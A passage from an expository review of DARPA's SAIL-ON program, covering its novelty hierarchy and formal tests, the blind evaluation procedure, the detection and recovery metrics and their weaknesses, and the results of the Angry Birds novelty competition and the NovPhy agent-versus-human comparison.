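Each type has a test that takes a sequence of transformations and returns true or false. Molineaux and colleagues illustrate the tests on a version of CartPole that can have several carts and agents as well as moving blocks. For relations, their example is a minimum distance between every block and every cart, which they introduce in three steps:

1. Add a function MIN-DIST(b, c), whose value is the minimum distance between block b and cart c.
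2. Add preconditions to the PUSH action so that an agent can push a cart only if the move respects the minimum distance.
3. Add a generator that gives each pair of block and cart a random minimum between 0 and 1 at the start.

The new function and preconditions are R-transformations, and the new generator is a T-transformation. In simplified notation, the sequence is a relation novelty if the new domain $d'$ contains a function $f$ for which

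$$\text{changed}(f, \mathbf{t}) \;\wedge\; |\text{entities}(f)| > 1 \;\wedge\; \text{static}(f, d')$$

Here $\text{changed}(f, \mathbf{t})$ means that some step in $\mathbf{t}$ creates $f$, replaces the distribution of its starting values, or adds or removes a condition that mentions it. The set $\text{entities}(f)$ contains the arguments of $f$ that are objects or agents. The last condition, $\text{static}(f, d')$, means that no action, event or process changes the value of $f$ during play. Molineaux and colleagues also require $f$ to be relevant, meaning it affects the world's dynamics or an agent's score.

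MIN-DIST meets every condition. Step 1 creates it, its arguments are two entities (a block and a cart), and its values stay fixed once the scenario starts. It is relevant because it limits when an agent can push.

But the same sequence also passes the test for object novelty, which accepts any new function that takes an object as an argument and affects the dynamics. Blocks and carts are both objects. The hierarchy's designers intended its types to be mutually exclusive, but the formal tests allow them to overlap.

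The minimum distance adds preconditions to PUSH, so it would also be an action novelty if the tested agent could not push. Molineaux and colleagues require the changed action to be one that agents of the tested agent's type cannot perform. One of their own examples of an action novelty, the budget for pushes, applies to any agent that pushes, so it also appears to fail this requirement unless the tested agent belongs to a separate type.

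### Is a new tactic a novelty?

Holder and colleagues classify a chess opponent's use of an unfamiliar opening as an agent novelty. But the January 2022 list defines an action as goal-oriented behavior by another agent, which describes a new opening at least as well. If the opponent also starts playing for a draw instead of a win, the change could be a goal novelty too.

Under the formal definitions, the opponent's new opening is not a novelty of any of the eight types. An agent novelty requires a new type of agent, or a new or redistributed property of agents that affects the dynamics. An action novelty requires new preconditions or effects, but the opponent is still making ordinary legal moves. A goal novelty requires a new performance calculation, which isn't needed when the opponent still plays to win. The opening doesn't meet the other five definitions either, because a T-SAL domain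 specifies which actions agents can take but not which ones they will choose. The opponent's strategy is not part of $d$ or $sg$, so the environment has not changed.

A designer could get a different answer by describing the opponent differently. In Molineaux and colleagues' CartPole, each agent has a property that determines how hard it pushes, and they count a change in this property as an agent novelty. Similarly, a designer could give chess players an "opening style" property that affects the game's dynamics, and a new opening would then be an agent novelty. Without such a property, the formal scheme leaves out changes like the cyclic attacks on Go programs, which Holder and colleagues treat as a standard example of open-world novelty.

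The goal test, by contrast, is too permissive. Any replacement of the performance calculation passes, even one that changes only the tested agent's objective, though the written definition mostly excludes such changes.

The tests work better for separating environment novelties from event novelties. The written definitions overlap, since a gust of wind can be independent of any specific entity and also not result from anyone's choice. Molineaux and colleagues distinguish the two by what triggers the change. In one of their CartPole examples, a gravitational jump tilts the poles every 20 time units whatever the agents do, so it is an environment novelty. In another, a moving gravitational anomaly pulls only carts already in motion. This is an event novelty because agents can affect whether a cart is moving. In the chess examples, the advance of all the pieces on a fixed schedule is an environment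 novelty, while the return of a captured piece is an event novelty because a player must first capture it.

Chadwick and colleagues found borderline cases when they applied the hierarchy to a simulated mission in which an AI-controlled fighter jet must destroy an ammunition store while avoiding two missile launchers. They classed a launcher that becomes mobile as an action novelty, but as an interaction novelty if it moves toward the jet. They classed a sensor that stops sending data as a relation novelty, and one that sends false data as an interaction novelty. The formal tests cannot settle the sensor cases because T-SAL cannot describe what an agent can observe, a failing that Molineaux and colleagues acknowledge. The same failing excludes the broken instrument that Boult and colleagues used to illustrate their theory.

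### Theory, order and ambiguity

One objection is that the hierarchy has no theoretical basis. Langley (2022), in *Constraints on Theories of Open-World Learning*, provides a standard for judging it, though he does not discuss the hierarchy itself. He argues that scientific theories explain observations by proposing structures and the processes that act on those structures. Atomic theory, for example, proposes that molecules are made of atoms and that chemical reactions rearrange those atoms. A theory of open-world learning should likewise make claims about how an agent represents and revises its knowledge, and the hierarchy makes no claims about either. Langley also thinks a complete theory should cover changes in the agent's own motives, which the hierarchy mostly leaves out.

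Doctor and colleagues offer a possible defense of the hierarchy by distinguishing theories, ontologies and categories. For them, a theory can describe anything conceptually possible, an ontology classifies what is realistic, and categories pick out a subset that is practically important and scientifically useful. If the hierarchy is only a set of categories, it does not have to explain anything. That reading is sensible, but a set of categories falls short of the theory DARPA had asked for. Chadwick and colleagues called the hierarchy an ontology. T-SAL makes the categories more precise, but it meets only part of Langley's standard because it describes environments and does not explain how agents learn.

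Chadwick and colleagues say that higher-numbered types are more complex in one sense, but not necessarily harder to detect, characterize or accommodate. Molineaux and colleagues say they kept the word "hierarchy" for historical reasons and expect no hierarchical relationship between the types, though higher-numbered types may require more sophisticated models of the world. Molineaux and colleagues tested no agents and left the question of which types are difficult to future research. The order of the types matched the program's timetable, and the separate labels for easy, medium and hard suggest that teams did not treat a type's number as a measure of difficulty.

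The most serious objection is that the same change can belong to different types depending on how it is described. Molineaux and colleagues acknowledge this and say that design choices have sometimes changed a novelty's type. For example, they count starting every cart near a block as an object novelty, because T-SAL stores position as a property of a single cart or block, whereas Holder and colleagues count swapping the starting positions of rooks and bishops as a relation novelty. The problem is worse for agents that learn their own models, because an agent's description of the world may differ from the designer's and still fit the same observations.

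When a novelty fit more than one type, Chadwick and colleagues assigned it to the type that fit best, which leaves the decision to individual judgment. Molineaux and Dannenhauer had developed an alternative in 2021 that compares the original and changed environments along fixed dimensions, without describing the steps between them. They say it leaves much less room for conflicting descriptions but is harder to verify and does not capture categories that people find intuitive. With Kildebeck, they present T-SAL as a basis for common standards and expect later researchers to define more useful categories.

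This is a reasonable answer for domain teams, because a team that publishes its T-SAL description and its transformations gives others a precise record of the change, even if they disagree about its type. The ambiguity matters more when evaluators grade agents. In the program's last phase, DARPA expected agents to characterize novelties using the hierarchy, in a language that the agent and domain teams had agreed on. Agreeing on the vocabulary helps, but an agent with an accurate model of the change could still choose a different type from the evaluators and lose credit.

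## How agents were tested on changes they were not told about

SAIL-ON's testbeds ranged from board games to image recognition, but the evaluators ran much the same experiment in all of them. They gave an agent a series of games or tasks, changed something partway through without warning, and measured how soon the agent reported the change and how well it performed afterward.

### One trial, step by step

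Each game or task was an instance, and a series of instances was a trial. Pinto, Renz and colleagues, in *Measuring the Performance of Open-World AI Systems*, give the fullest account of the procedure. Some of them worked on the Angry Birds testbed at the Australian National University, and the others were at the Naval Research Laboratory, a US government laboratory. Applied to Monopoly, their procedure runs as follows:

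1. The agent team prepares its agent on ordinary Monopoly, by training it, writing rules for it or both.
2. The evaluators start the agent in its initial state and give it ordinary games in a fixed order, with one attempt at each.
3. At some point they change the game, for instance by adding a third die. The change stays in force for the rest of the trial.
4. After each game they record the result and the agent's estimate of the probability that the world has changed. The agent also supplies a threshold, and an estimate above it counts as a report of novelty.
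5. A baseline agent, which plays the ordinary game well but has no machinery for novelty, goes through the same series for comparison.
6. The evaluators reset the agent and start another trial, with the change at a different point.

Agents are reset between trials, so an agent can learn during a trial but can't carry anything over to the next one, which may contain the same novelty. In Monopoly, the evaluators allowed at most three hours per game.

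Trials varied in length. *Generating Novelty in Open-World Multi-Agent Strategic Board Games* gives an example of a trial with 40 Monopoly games in which the change came at game 10. Later Monopoly trials had 100 games, each against three baseline agents. A trial in Pinto and colleagues' Angry Birds experiment had 10 to 20 ordinary levels followed by 100 novel ones. A lasting novelty could still vary from game to game. For example, the Monopoly evaluators could draw a new number of dice between three and five before each game, as long as the odds of each number stayed the same.

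Pinto and colleagues assume that agents have been told a change happens only once per trial, so an agent that has reported one does not need to watch for a second change or a return to normal. An agent in the real world would not have that assurance.

### How separate the testers were from the builders

DARPA gave each testbed to a single domain team and required it to support at least two agent teams. The domain team wrote the hidden novelties, ran the agents and scored them. *Integrating Planning, Execution and Monitoring in the presence of Open World Novelties* (Gopalakrishnan, Soni and colleagues, 2021) describes this arrangement from an agent team's perspective. The team, from Arizona State University and Tufts University, built a Monopoly agent, and an evaluator with separate DARPA funding tested it. The evaluator gave the team scores by type and difficulty of novelty but kept the novelties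 secret even after the results were in. When the agent fell behind a competitor on hard class novelties, the team could not check which changes were responsible.

Agent teams did receive a few sample novelties. The Monopoly evaluators had a hidden library of about 45 to 50 novelties. They occasionally released a small set that they had already used, and tested agents on the rest in the next evaluation. *OpenMIND*, a presentation by Musliner, Pelican and colleagues on a planning agent of that name, also mentions a "very small set" of examples from the simulation developers. It describes testing on unrevealed novelties as an innovation of the whole program and calls it single-blind. The Monopoly team used the term "double-blind", which is less accurate because the evaluators knew what they had changed. This matters less than it would in a drug trial, because a game's result leaves little room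 for an evaluator's judgment.

DARPA also planned for a government team to validate the agents independently in every phase. Musliner and colleagues thank the Naval Research Laboratory and three universities for making objective evaluations possible, so at least one government laboratory was closely involved. But the laboratory's researchers had also written the metrics paper with members of the Angry Birds team, so they were closer to the testers than an outside auditor would be.

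An agent can play only if its software exchanges data with the simulator in an agreed format. In its solicitation, DARPA told domain and agent teams to agree on that interface and to sign contracts on sharing information within three months of their awards. The teams were to meet about every six months. Agent teams were to send feedback on the novelty generators and help revise the novelty hierarchy, and DARPA encouraged them to share their own practice generators. DARPA also intended to use the mid-term evaluations to relax any targets that proved too ambitious.

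Some people also worked with both sides. Eric Kildebeck, who helped define the program's novelty types, co-wrote *A neurosymbolic cognitive architecture framework for handling novelties in open worlds* (Goel, Lymperopoulos and colleagues, 2024), which presents an agent architecture. This shows that people in the two groups knew each other, but not that anyone leaked a hidden novelty.

Scheirer explained that because the possible novelties are unlimited, even a small hint about what the evaluators will try can shrink an agent's search enormously. The data format could provide such a hint, for instance if an unfamiliar label appeared in the simulator's files just as the novelty began. The Monopoly evaluators asked agent teams not to exploit such cues and acknowledged that they were relying on good faith. They also ran each agent before the formal evaluation to check that it wouldn't crash,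 because a crash caused by the data format wouldn't be evidence of how the agent handles novelty.

The separation addressed DARPA's complaint about self-made tests, because SAIL-ON's agent teams did not choose the test novelties or see most of them. But the teams knew the broad types of novelty, knew that a change would persist, and had practiced on examples. A good score is therefore evidence that an agent can handle an unknown change within a familiar format.

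### Measuring detection

Evaluators of classifiers usually report accuracy, precision or recall, which count right and wrong answers one instance at a time. Pinto and colleagues argue that these measures are misleading when the instances come in a fixed order with a single change. Balanced accuracy, for example, averages the share of novel instances that the agent flags and the share of normal instances that it leaves unflagged. An agent that flags every instance scores 0.5, and so does one that flags none, although neither has detected the change. In their experiment, which covered 18 novelties with 50 trials each, one agent reported the change too early in 16% of the trials for one novelty, yet its accuracy on that novelty was 0.93 and its precision was 0.99.

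The program instead scored whole trials. A correctly detected trial is one in which the agent reports novelty after the change and never before it. Holder and colleagues list three detection metrics:

$$\text{CDT} = \frac{\text{correctly detected trials}}{\text{all trials}}$$

$$\text{FP} = \frac{\text{trials with at least one report before the change}}{\text{all trials}}$$

$$\text{FN-CDT} = \frac{\text{novel instances that passed before the report, summed over correctly detected trials}}{\text{correctly detected trials}}$$

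Suppose an agent goes through ten trials that all contain a novelty. It detects the change correctly in six, raises a false alarm in one and reports nothing in three. Its CDT is 0.6 and its FP is 0.1. If 0, 1, 1, 2, 3 and 5 novel games passed before its six correct reports, its FN-CDT is 12/6, or 2 games. *NovPhy* also counts the game in which the agent makes the report, so the same agent's delay would be 3 games by that measure. Pinto and colleagues call the false-positive measure WDT and the delay IDN, and Gopalakrishnan and colleagues call CDT "novelty detection accuracy".

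A trial does not count toward CDT if the agent reports novelty at any point in the normal phase. Pinto and colleagues chose this rule because an agent that reports too early cannot know how many normal instances remain. They describe CDT as independent of the number of normal instances, but this is true only of the formula, since the scores still depend on that number. If an agent has a 2% chance of a false alarm in each normal game, it has an 82% chance of getting through 10 games without one, but only a 67% chance of getting through 20. The same agent would therefore tend to have a lower CDT in trials with a longer normal phase.

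More surprisingly, Musliner and colleagues found that false alarms could raise an agent's CDT. OpenMIND had a "semi-random" detector in the Angry Birds testbed. When the team removed it, the share of trials with false positives fell, as intended, but so did CDT. They concluded that the false positives had helped because the evaluation was biased toward novelty.

A short calculation shows how this can happen. Suppose a detector ignores the game entirely and raises an alarm at random, with probability $q$ after each instance. In a trial with $m$ normal instances followed by $n$ novel ones, it detects the change "correctly" if it stays silent throughout the normal phase and then goes off at least once:

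$$P(\text{correct}) = (1-q)^m \times \left[1-(1-q)^n\right]$$

With $q = 0.02$ and 100 novel instances, the random detector scores a CDT of about 0.71 after 10 normal instances and 0.58 after 20, with an average delay of about 34 instances. One real agent in Pinto and colleagues' experiment had a CDT of 0.54 and a delay of 53 instances for one novelty. The random detector would look better on both measures. It would do worse only on the false-positive measure, because it would raise a false alarm in 18% to 33% of trials and the real agent never did. A CDT score therefore means little without the false-positive score. Evaluators could also reduce the advantage of random alarms by making the normal phase longer relative to the novel one.

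The delay measure can also be misleading, because it covers only the trials that an agent gets right. An agent that notices one obvious novelty immediately and misses nine subtle ones has a delay of zero, so it looks faster than an agent that finds all ten after a few games. Pinto and colleagues generally prefer the agent with the higher CDT, reasoning that it has more potential to improve by becoming faster.

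None of these metrics measures characterization, which Pinto and colleagues left to future work. The metrics also discard most of the information in an agent's probability estimates, since an estimate just above the threshold counts the same as near certainty. Scheirer thought evaluators should assess how uncertain an agent is when it meets something new.

### Measuring recovery

The other five metrics measure how well the agent performs its task after the change. They use whatever score suits the task, such as the percentage of games won, and compare the agent with the baseline agent. Novelty reaction performance (NRP) compares the agent after the novelty with the baseline before it:

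$$\text{NRP} = \frac{P_{\alpha,\text{post}}}{P_{\beta,\text{pre}}}$$

Here $P$ is average performance, $\alpha$ is the agent under test and $\beta$ is the baseline. An NRP of 1 means that the agent now does as well as the baseline did in the ordinary world. Performance task improvement (PTI) compares the two agents after the novelty, by giving the tested agent's share of their combined performance:

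$$\text{PTI} = \frac{P_{\alpha,\text{post}}}{P_{\alpha,\text{post}} + P_{\beta,\text{post}}}$$

A PTI above 0.5 means that the agent copes with the changed world better than the baseline does. The evaluators calculated NRP and PTI over all the novel instances (overall NRP, or ONRP, and overall PTI, or OPTI) and over the first 10% of them (initial NRP, or INRP, and initial PTI, or IPTI). They calculated asymptotic PTI (APTI) over the last 10%, by which time an agent has had its best chance to adapt.

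Suppose the baseline wins 80% of its games before a novelty and 30% after it, while the tested agent wins 60% after it. The agent's overall NRP is 0.60/0.80 = 0.75, or three-quarters of the baseline's pre-novelty performance. Its overall PTI is 0.60/(0.60 + 0.30) = 0.67.

These two numbers don't show whether the agent adapted. Suppose two agents each win 60% of 100 novel games, while the baseline wins 30% throughout. One agent learns, winning 40% of the first ten games and 70% of the last ten. The other wins a steady 60% because its way of playing does not depend on whatever changed.

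| Metric | Novel games covered | Agent that learns | Agent that never adapts |
|---|---|---|---|
| ONRP | All | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| INRP | First 10% | 0.50 | 0.75 |
| OPTI | All | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| IPTI | First 10% | 0.57 | 0.67 |
| APTI | Last 10% | 0.70 | 0.67 |

The agent that never adapts ties on both overall measures, wins on both initial measures and falls only slightly behind at the end. Holder and colleagues call such an agent "robust" and report that some appeared in the program. These scores are fair for a user who only needs the job done, but they are not enough for a researcher who wants to know whether an adaptation method works.

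Pinto and colleagues proposed a measure that would help, called double-ended novelty reaction performance (DNRP). It compares the agent's late performance with its own early performance:

$$\text{DNRP} = \frac{P_{\alpha,\text{late}}}{P_{\alpha,\text{early}} + P_{\alpha,\text{late}}}$$

The learning agent in the table scores 0.70/1.10 = 0.64, and the steady one scores 0.50. An agent that adapts fully in the first novel game also scores about 0.50, because it has no improvement left to make. Pinto and colleagues acknowledge this ambiguity. Evaluators could resolve it by checking whether the agent's performance dropped when the novelty was introduced, but they would need to know how it performed before then.

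None of the eight metrics that Holder and colleagues list includes the agent's own performance before the change. NRP takes its "before" figure from the baseline, so an agent that was stronger to begin with keeps that advantage in its score. The steady agent in the table would get the same scores whether it had won 95% of its games before the change, and so lost a great deal of skill, or 60%, and lost none. The Monopoly evaluators did record each agent's win rate before the novelty. Gopalakrishnan and colleagues' agent won 76% of its ordinary games, compared with 64% for the next best team, so part of its lead after novelties may reflect better play.

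DNRP is also missing from the final list. A reader can compare initial with asymptotic PTI instead, but PTI can rise without the agent learning anything. If the agent stays at 60% while the baseline falls from 40% to 20%, the agent's PTI rises from 0.60 to 0.75.

### Other ways the recovery scores can mislead

NRP depends heavily on whether a novelty makes the task easier or harder. Pinto and colleagues call a change a "bonus" if it lets the best agents beat the baseline's normal performance, and a "hazard" if it prevents them from reaching it. In one hazard case in their Angry Birds experiment, an agent scored only 0.12 on NRP because the novelty made high scores impossible, but it scored 0.74 on the measure now called asymptotic PTI because it did far better than the baseline. In a bonus case, another agent had a higher NRP of 0.52, but its asymptotic PTI of 0.49 means it did slightly worse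 than a baseline that could not adapt.

Those NRP values are on an older scale, where an agent that equals the baseline scores 0.5 instead of 1. Pinto and colleagues divided the agent's performance after the novelty by the sum of that performance and the baseline's performance before the novelty. On their scale, the invented agent with an NRP of 0.75 would score 0.60/1.40 = 0.43. The Monopoly team at one point used the same name for the percentage change in an agent's own win ratio. Scores from different papers are therefore comparable only if the papers use the same formula.

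PTI avoids the problem of easy and hard novelties but does not reflect the absolute level of performance. An agent that wins 2% of its games when the baseline wins 1% has the same PTI as an agent that wins 60% when the baseline wins 30%. If the baseline wins nothing, a single win gives the tested agent a perfect score of 1. Because PTI is relative to the baseline, the choice of baseline also matters. Angry Birds had no clear best agent, so Pinto and colleagues used the average of three competition entrants. Weaker entrants would have made every tested agent look better.

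The initial and asymptotic versions can also be based on very few games. In the 40-game Monopoly example, 10% of the novel phase is about three games, so one lucky win shifts the result by roughly a third. The evaluators therefore repeated trials many times and reported standard errors.

Chadwick and colleagues planned to use CDT, delay, NRP and its asymptotic and double-ended versions in the program's military simulation. They also proposed a three-value mission score. An agent would get 1 for a successful mission in which it detected and characterized the novelty, 0.5 if it detected the novelty but understood it only well enough to justify aborting, and 0 for failure. This scheme does not assign a value to an agent that completes the mission without noticing the novelty. The older metrics handle that case better because they score detection and performance separately.

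### Results that reviewers cannot check

Secrecy made the tests fairer but the results harder to verify. Gopalakrishnan and colleagues' paper reports how often the agent detected "hard" representation novelties, but a reviewer can't see what those novelties were, judge whether they were hard, or rule out a mistake in the simulator. Simulator mistakes were enough of a concern that Musliner and colleagues included "Simulation Bug or Novelty?" among their lessons.

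Holder and colleagues concede that hidden novelties make it hard for peer reviewers to verify results, but they consider the secrecy essential for building open-world agents. They also have a stake in the matter, since Senator managed the program, Loyall's company built one of the agents, and Holder's university is one of three that Musliner and colleagues thank for their work on the evaluations.

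Their defense is convincing for the period before a test, since a team that knows the novelty can prepare its agent for it. It is weaker once evaluators have finished with a novelty, because they can then publish it with the agent's code and logs so that anyone can rerun the agent and check its score. Published novelties would no longer surprise the builders of new agents, so evaluators would have to keep writing replacements. The Monopoly team already did part of this by releasing used novelties in small batches and publishing its simulator, and SAIL-ON teams had a shared public code repository by 2023. The retrospective gives no scores from the program's three major evaluations and instead refers readers to that repository and to papers from a 2022 symposium.

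## Angry Birds: physics puzzles, the novelty competition and human scores

Researchers at the Australian National University built SAIL-ON's Angry Birds testbed and opened it to outside teams in a public competition. After the 2021 contest, they published the novelties they had hidden from entrants, along with every entrant's scores. They later measured how well people cope with changes to the same game, so the agents' scores can be compared with human scores.

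### Why this game

In Angry Birds, a player fires birds from a slingshot at pigs, which usually shelter behind structures of wood, ice and stone. To solve a level, the player must destroy every pig with the birds available. For each shot, the player chooses where to pull the bird back to and, for some birds, when to tap to trigger a special power. Gravity, friction and collisions then determine the result.

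An agent has to estimate the result of a shot, because the game gives it no masses or friction values and no simulator for rehearsing it. *Angry Birds as a Challenge for Artificial Intelligence* (2016) explains that competition agents received only screenshots, from which they had to predict the consequences of each possible shot. People handle objects of unknown weight and slipperiness in much the same way, by drawing on experience with similar things. The game therefore suits research on novelty. If wood starts to behave differently from what an agent has learned, the agent's only evidence is a few surprising shots.

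Angry Birds is hard for AI agents even without novelty. Wolter, Haase and Kirsch, whose agent dominated the competition at the time, wrote in 2023 that AI had not come close to the performance of average human players. They attributed this to a lack of dynamics in common agent architectures. A low score after a novelty may therefore reflect poor play in general as well as a failure to adapt.

### The Science Birds Novelty testbed

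Xue, Pinto and colleagues built the testbed, described in *Science Birds Novelty* (2022), by extensively modifying an open-source research clone of the game. An agent can request a screenshot of 480 by 640 pixels, a symbolic description of the level, or both. The description gives each visible object's outline, colors and identification number, so an agent can track a bird's flight without vision software. Xue and colleagues added the symbolic description because errors in computer vision can significantly lower an agent's score on physical reasoning.

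People design the novelties by changing the game's settings or code, and they decide which novelty appears, where, and when in a trial. This gives experimenters precise control, but it differs from DARPA's preference for generators that produce changes unpredictably. A separate program can generate unlimited ordinary levels for training.

The testbed came with 12 public sample novelties, based on the program's early levels:

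- **Class:** A new kind of block has the properties of wood, except that its linear drag, which slows its motion, is 25 instead of 1.
- **Attribute:** Ordinary wood has its drag raised from 1 to 25, or the red bird's bounciness rises from 0.3 to 0.9.
- **Representation:** All colors turn gray, or the screenshot and symbolic description rotate by 180 degrees.

The drag novelty is applied in one version to a block that looks new and in another to wood that looks unchanged. An evaluator could compare an agent's results on the two versions to measure how much the agent relies on unfamiliar appearances.

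### The novelty track

The Angry Birds competition, AIBIRDS, began in 2012 and has usually taken place at the International Joint Conference on Artificial Intelligence (IJCAI). In the standard track, agents have 30 minutes to play eight new levels in each elimination round. The organizers added the novelty track in 2021. IJCAI's *Competitions* (2022) announced it again for 2022, and IJCAI (2023) did so for 2023. Both announcements predate the contests and contain no scores. It is unclear whether the track still ran in 2025 or 2026.

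For the 2021 contest, the organizers prepared six hidden novelties, two from each of the three levels:

- **Class:** an egg-shaped object that cost the agent 10,000 points when hit, and a new bird that slid along the ground
- **Attribute:** red pigs, and a stronger launch for the red bird
- **Representation:** an upside-down game, and a color map with its red and blue channels swapped

Each agent played ten trials per novelty and ten more with no novelty, about 3,500 games in all. A novelty trial had between 0 and 10 ordinary games followed by 40 novel ones, but entrants did not know these numbers. Agents reported novelty as in SAIL-ON's own trials, except that the organizers set the threshold at 0.5 for everyone. An agent received its game score if it destroyed all the pigs and zero otherwise. The agent with the highest total over the novel games won.

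| Entrant (2021) | Trials correctly detected | Novel games needed | Class score (millions) | Attribute score (millions) | Representation score (millions) | Total (millions) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIMARRON (University of Massachusetts Amherst) | 67% | 3.23 | 24.0 | 16.4 | 9.2 | 49.7 |
| Dongqing 1 (Bytedance and Monash University) | 67% | 3.13 | 24.1 | 9.7 | 7.4 | 41.2 |
| HYDRA (Palo Alto Research Center and University of Pennsylvania) | 83% | 9.86 | 19.0 | 10.5 | 8.2 | 37.8 |
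| BamBirds (University of Bamberg) | 6% | 1 | 25.3 | 6.6 | 4.4 | 36.2 |
| OpenMIND (Smart Information Flow Technologies) | 68% | 1.49 | 17.7 | 6.9 | 3.9 | 28.4 |
| Shiro (NIAD-QE) | 5% | 1 | 13.2 | 4.3 | 1.9 | 19.5 |

CIMARRON won the novelty competition, and OpenMIND won the separate award for detection. The detection score was the share of trials in which the agent correctly detected novelty, multiplied by the number of games it avoided by reporting early. HYDRA, which repairs its own planning model, detected novelty in the most trials but needed almost ten novel games on average to do so.

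With so few ordinary games, even random alarms could produce a high detection rate. If every length of ordinary phase from 0 to 10 games was equally likely, a detector that raised an alarm at random after 5% of games would correctly detect novelty in about 68% of trials. That matches the detection rates of CIMARRON, Dongqing 1 and OpenMIND, but the random detector would need about 14 novel games on average, compared with their 1.5 to 3.2. Their speed is therefore better evidence than their detection rates that they had noticed the novelty. HYDRA's 83% detection rate is higher than random alarms at any fixed rate could achieve.

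Detection and task performance often diverged. BamBirds, which had won the standard track in 2019, rarely reported a novelty but had the highest score of any entrant on class novelties. On representation novelties, OpenMIND had the maximum detection score of 39, meaning that it reported the change after the first novel game in every trial. Yet it scored fewer points on those games than BamBirds, which almost never reported the change. Holder and colleagues similarly concluded from the program as a whole that performance after a novelty does not depend directly on accurate detection.

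Like SAIL-ON's recovery metrics, the competition score leaves out each agent's performance before the change, so it does not measure how much any entrant adapted. CIMARRON's large lead on attribute novelties might come from learning, from a method that the changes did not affect, or from better play to begin with. Scores on the ordinary games would help to separate these explanations, but Xue and colleagues do not report them.

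### NovPhy's matched puzzles

The same laboratory then built NovPhy, a set of puzzles in which agents cannot avoid the novelty. *NovPhy* appeared as a preprint in 2023 and in a journal in 2024, and all the scores below come from the preprint. The team took five physical scenarios from an earlier testbed for physical reasoning. In the first, the agent destroys its target with a single force, and in the second, with several forces. In the other three, the agent has to roll a round object into the target, drop an object onto it or slide an object into it.

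The team designed one novelty for each of the eight types in SAIL-ON's hierarchy and applied every novelty to every scenario, which produced 40 task templates. Each template is a puzzle design that software turns into many levels by moving objects around and adding distractions. The team supplied 350 levels per template. They also added an "external agent" called Air Turbulence, a patch of air that pushes objects upward, to the ordinary game because Angry Birds otherwise has no other agent whose actions or goals could change.

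Two design rules set NovPhy apart from ordinary Angry Birds levels with a novelty added. One is that no solution can bypass the novelty. The team explains this with bowling, where a throw has an initial phase (launching the ball), a middle phase (rolling) and a final phase (hitting the pins). If the floor becomes slippery, every successful throw must still cross it. Similarly, each NovPhy novelty affects at least one phase of the solution.

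Under the other rule, each novel template has a matching normal template, made by removing the novelty and adjusting the level until the agent can solve it. The two templates require different solution paths, meaning different sequences of physical interactions, so an agent cannot pass the novel tasks by repeating the shot that worked in the normal ones. With gravity inverted, for example, a ball can roll up a ramp toward a pig that it could not otherwise reach.

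### The agents and the players

The team tested 11 agents. Four of them received no notice of the novelty:

- **Datalab and Eagle's Wing**, former competition winners, choose among handwritten strategies such as hitting exposed pigs or toppling structures.
- **Pig Shooter** always aims at a pig.
- **Random** picks a release point at random.

The other seven were told when the novelty began, so the team measured only how they adapted. Six use deep reinforcement learning. Three of these are versions of a deep Q-network (DQN), a neural network that estimates how good each possible action is, and three are versions of a "Relational" agent, which adds a module for relationships between objects. The Offline versions stop learning after training, the Online versions keep training during the novel tasks, and the Adapt versions use NAPPING, a component that the same laboratory designed for rapid adaptation.

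The seventh, Naive Adapt, shoots at pigs until it learns that a novelty has begun. It then tries combinations of target, trajectory and delay until one solves a level, and reuses that combination until it fails.

Each agent played 40 trials for each of the 40 pairings of novelty and scenario. A trial had 1 to 40 normal tasks followed by 40 novel ones. The learning agents had trained on normal tasks from the same template. The 47 human volunteers, aged 20 to 35, had played the game occasionally or never. Each volunteer played ten trials with different pairings, and each trial had 1 to 4 normal tasks followed by 4 novel ones.

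NovPhy has two measures of adaptation. Let $p_i$ be the share of trials in which the player passes the $i$-th novel task, and let $n$ be the number of novel tasks. The area under the success curve (AUS) is the average pass rate over all the novel tasks, and asymptotic performance (AP) is the average over the last $m$:

$$\text{AUS} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} p_i \qquad\qquad \text{AP} = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=n-m+1}^{n} p_i$$

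The team set $m$ to half the novel tasks, or 20 for agents and 2 for people. The pass rate in the first half is therefore $2 \times \text{AUS} - \text{AP}$, and comparing the two halves roughly measures how fast each player improved. The table averages the 2023 results over the eight novelties. The delay includes the task in which the player reported the novelty.

| Player | Trials correctly detected | Delay in tasks | Pass rate, first half | Pass rate, second half |
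|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 0.96 | 1.07 | 0.65 | 0.84 |
| DQN Adapt | Told | – | 0.38 | 0.44 |
| Relational Adapt | Told | – | 0.37 | 0.44 |
| DQN Online | Told | – | 0.20 | 0.19 |
| Naive Adapt | Told | – | 0.15 | 0.18 |
| Relational Online | Told | – | 0.16 | 0.16 |
| DQN Offline | Told | – | 0.16 | 0.15 |
| Relational Offline | Told | – | 0.14 | 0.13 |
| Eagle's Wing | 0.45 | 10 | 0.14 | 0.13 |
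| Datalab | 0.45 | 8 | 0.12 | 0.10 |
| Random | 0.28 | 15 | 0.02 | 0.02 |
| Pig Shooter | 0.15 | 5 | 0.01 | 0.01 |

People passed about 65% of their first two novel tasks and 84% of their last two. The Adapt agents still passed only 44% of tasks 21 to 40. The Online agents did no better in those tasks than in the first 20, so 40 tasks were too few for ordinary reinforcement learning to recover. This supports the program's view that such learning is too slow for sudden changes, at least for these two networks.

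### Where the agents failed

The averages hide large differences between novelties. The next table gives the pass rates in the second half of the novel tasks.

| Type | Novelty | People | DQN Adapt | Relational Adapt | DQN Offline |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Objects | A pig or block has a new color | 0.95 | 0.79 | 0.80 | 0.65 |
| Agents | A fan blows objects to the right | 0.85 | 0.73 | 0.67 | 0.06 |
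| Actions | Air Turbulence pushes up harder | 0.78 | 0.56 | 0.63 | 0.07 |
| Interactions | Round wooden objects repel each other and attract other objects | 0.69 | 0.75 | 0.72 | 0.10 |
| Relations | The slingshot moves to the right side | 0.97 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Environment | Gravity is inverted | 0.92 | 0.01 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Goals | Air Turbulence pushes down instead of up | 0.78 | 0.45 | 0.54 | 0.07 |
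| Events | A storm begins after the first bird dies | 0.76 | 0.21 | 0.20 | 0.27 |

The Adapt agents did well when they needed to choose a different target or trajectory. On the fan novelty, DQN Adapt's pass rate rose from 0.51 in the first half to 0.73 in the second, while the Offline version stayed at 0.06. The two versions started with the same kind of network and training, so NAPPING probably accounts for most of the difference. On the magnetic novelty, both Adapt agents finished ahead of people, but they had 40 tasks to learn from. The team found that the agents had not matched people within the first four.

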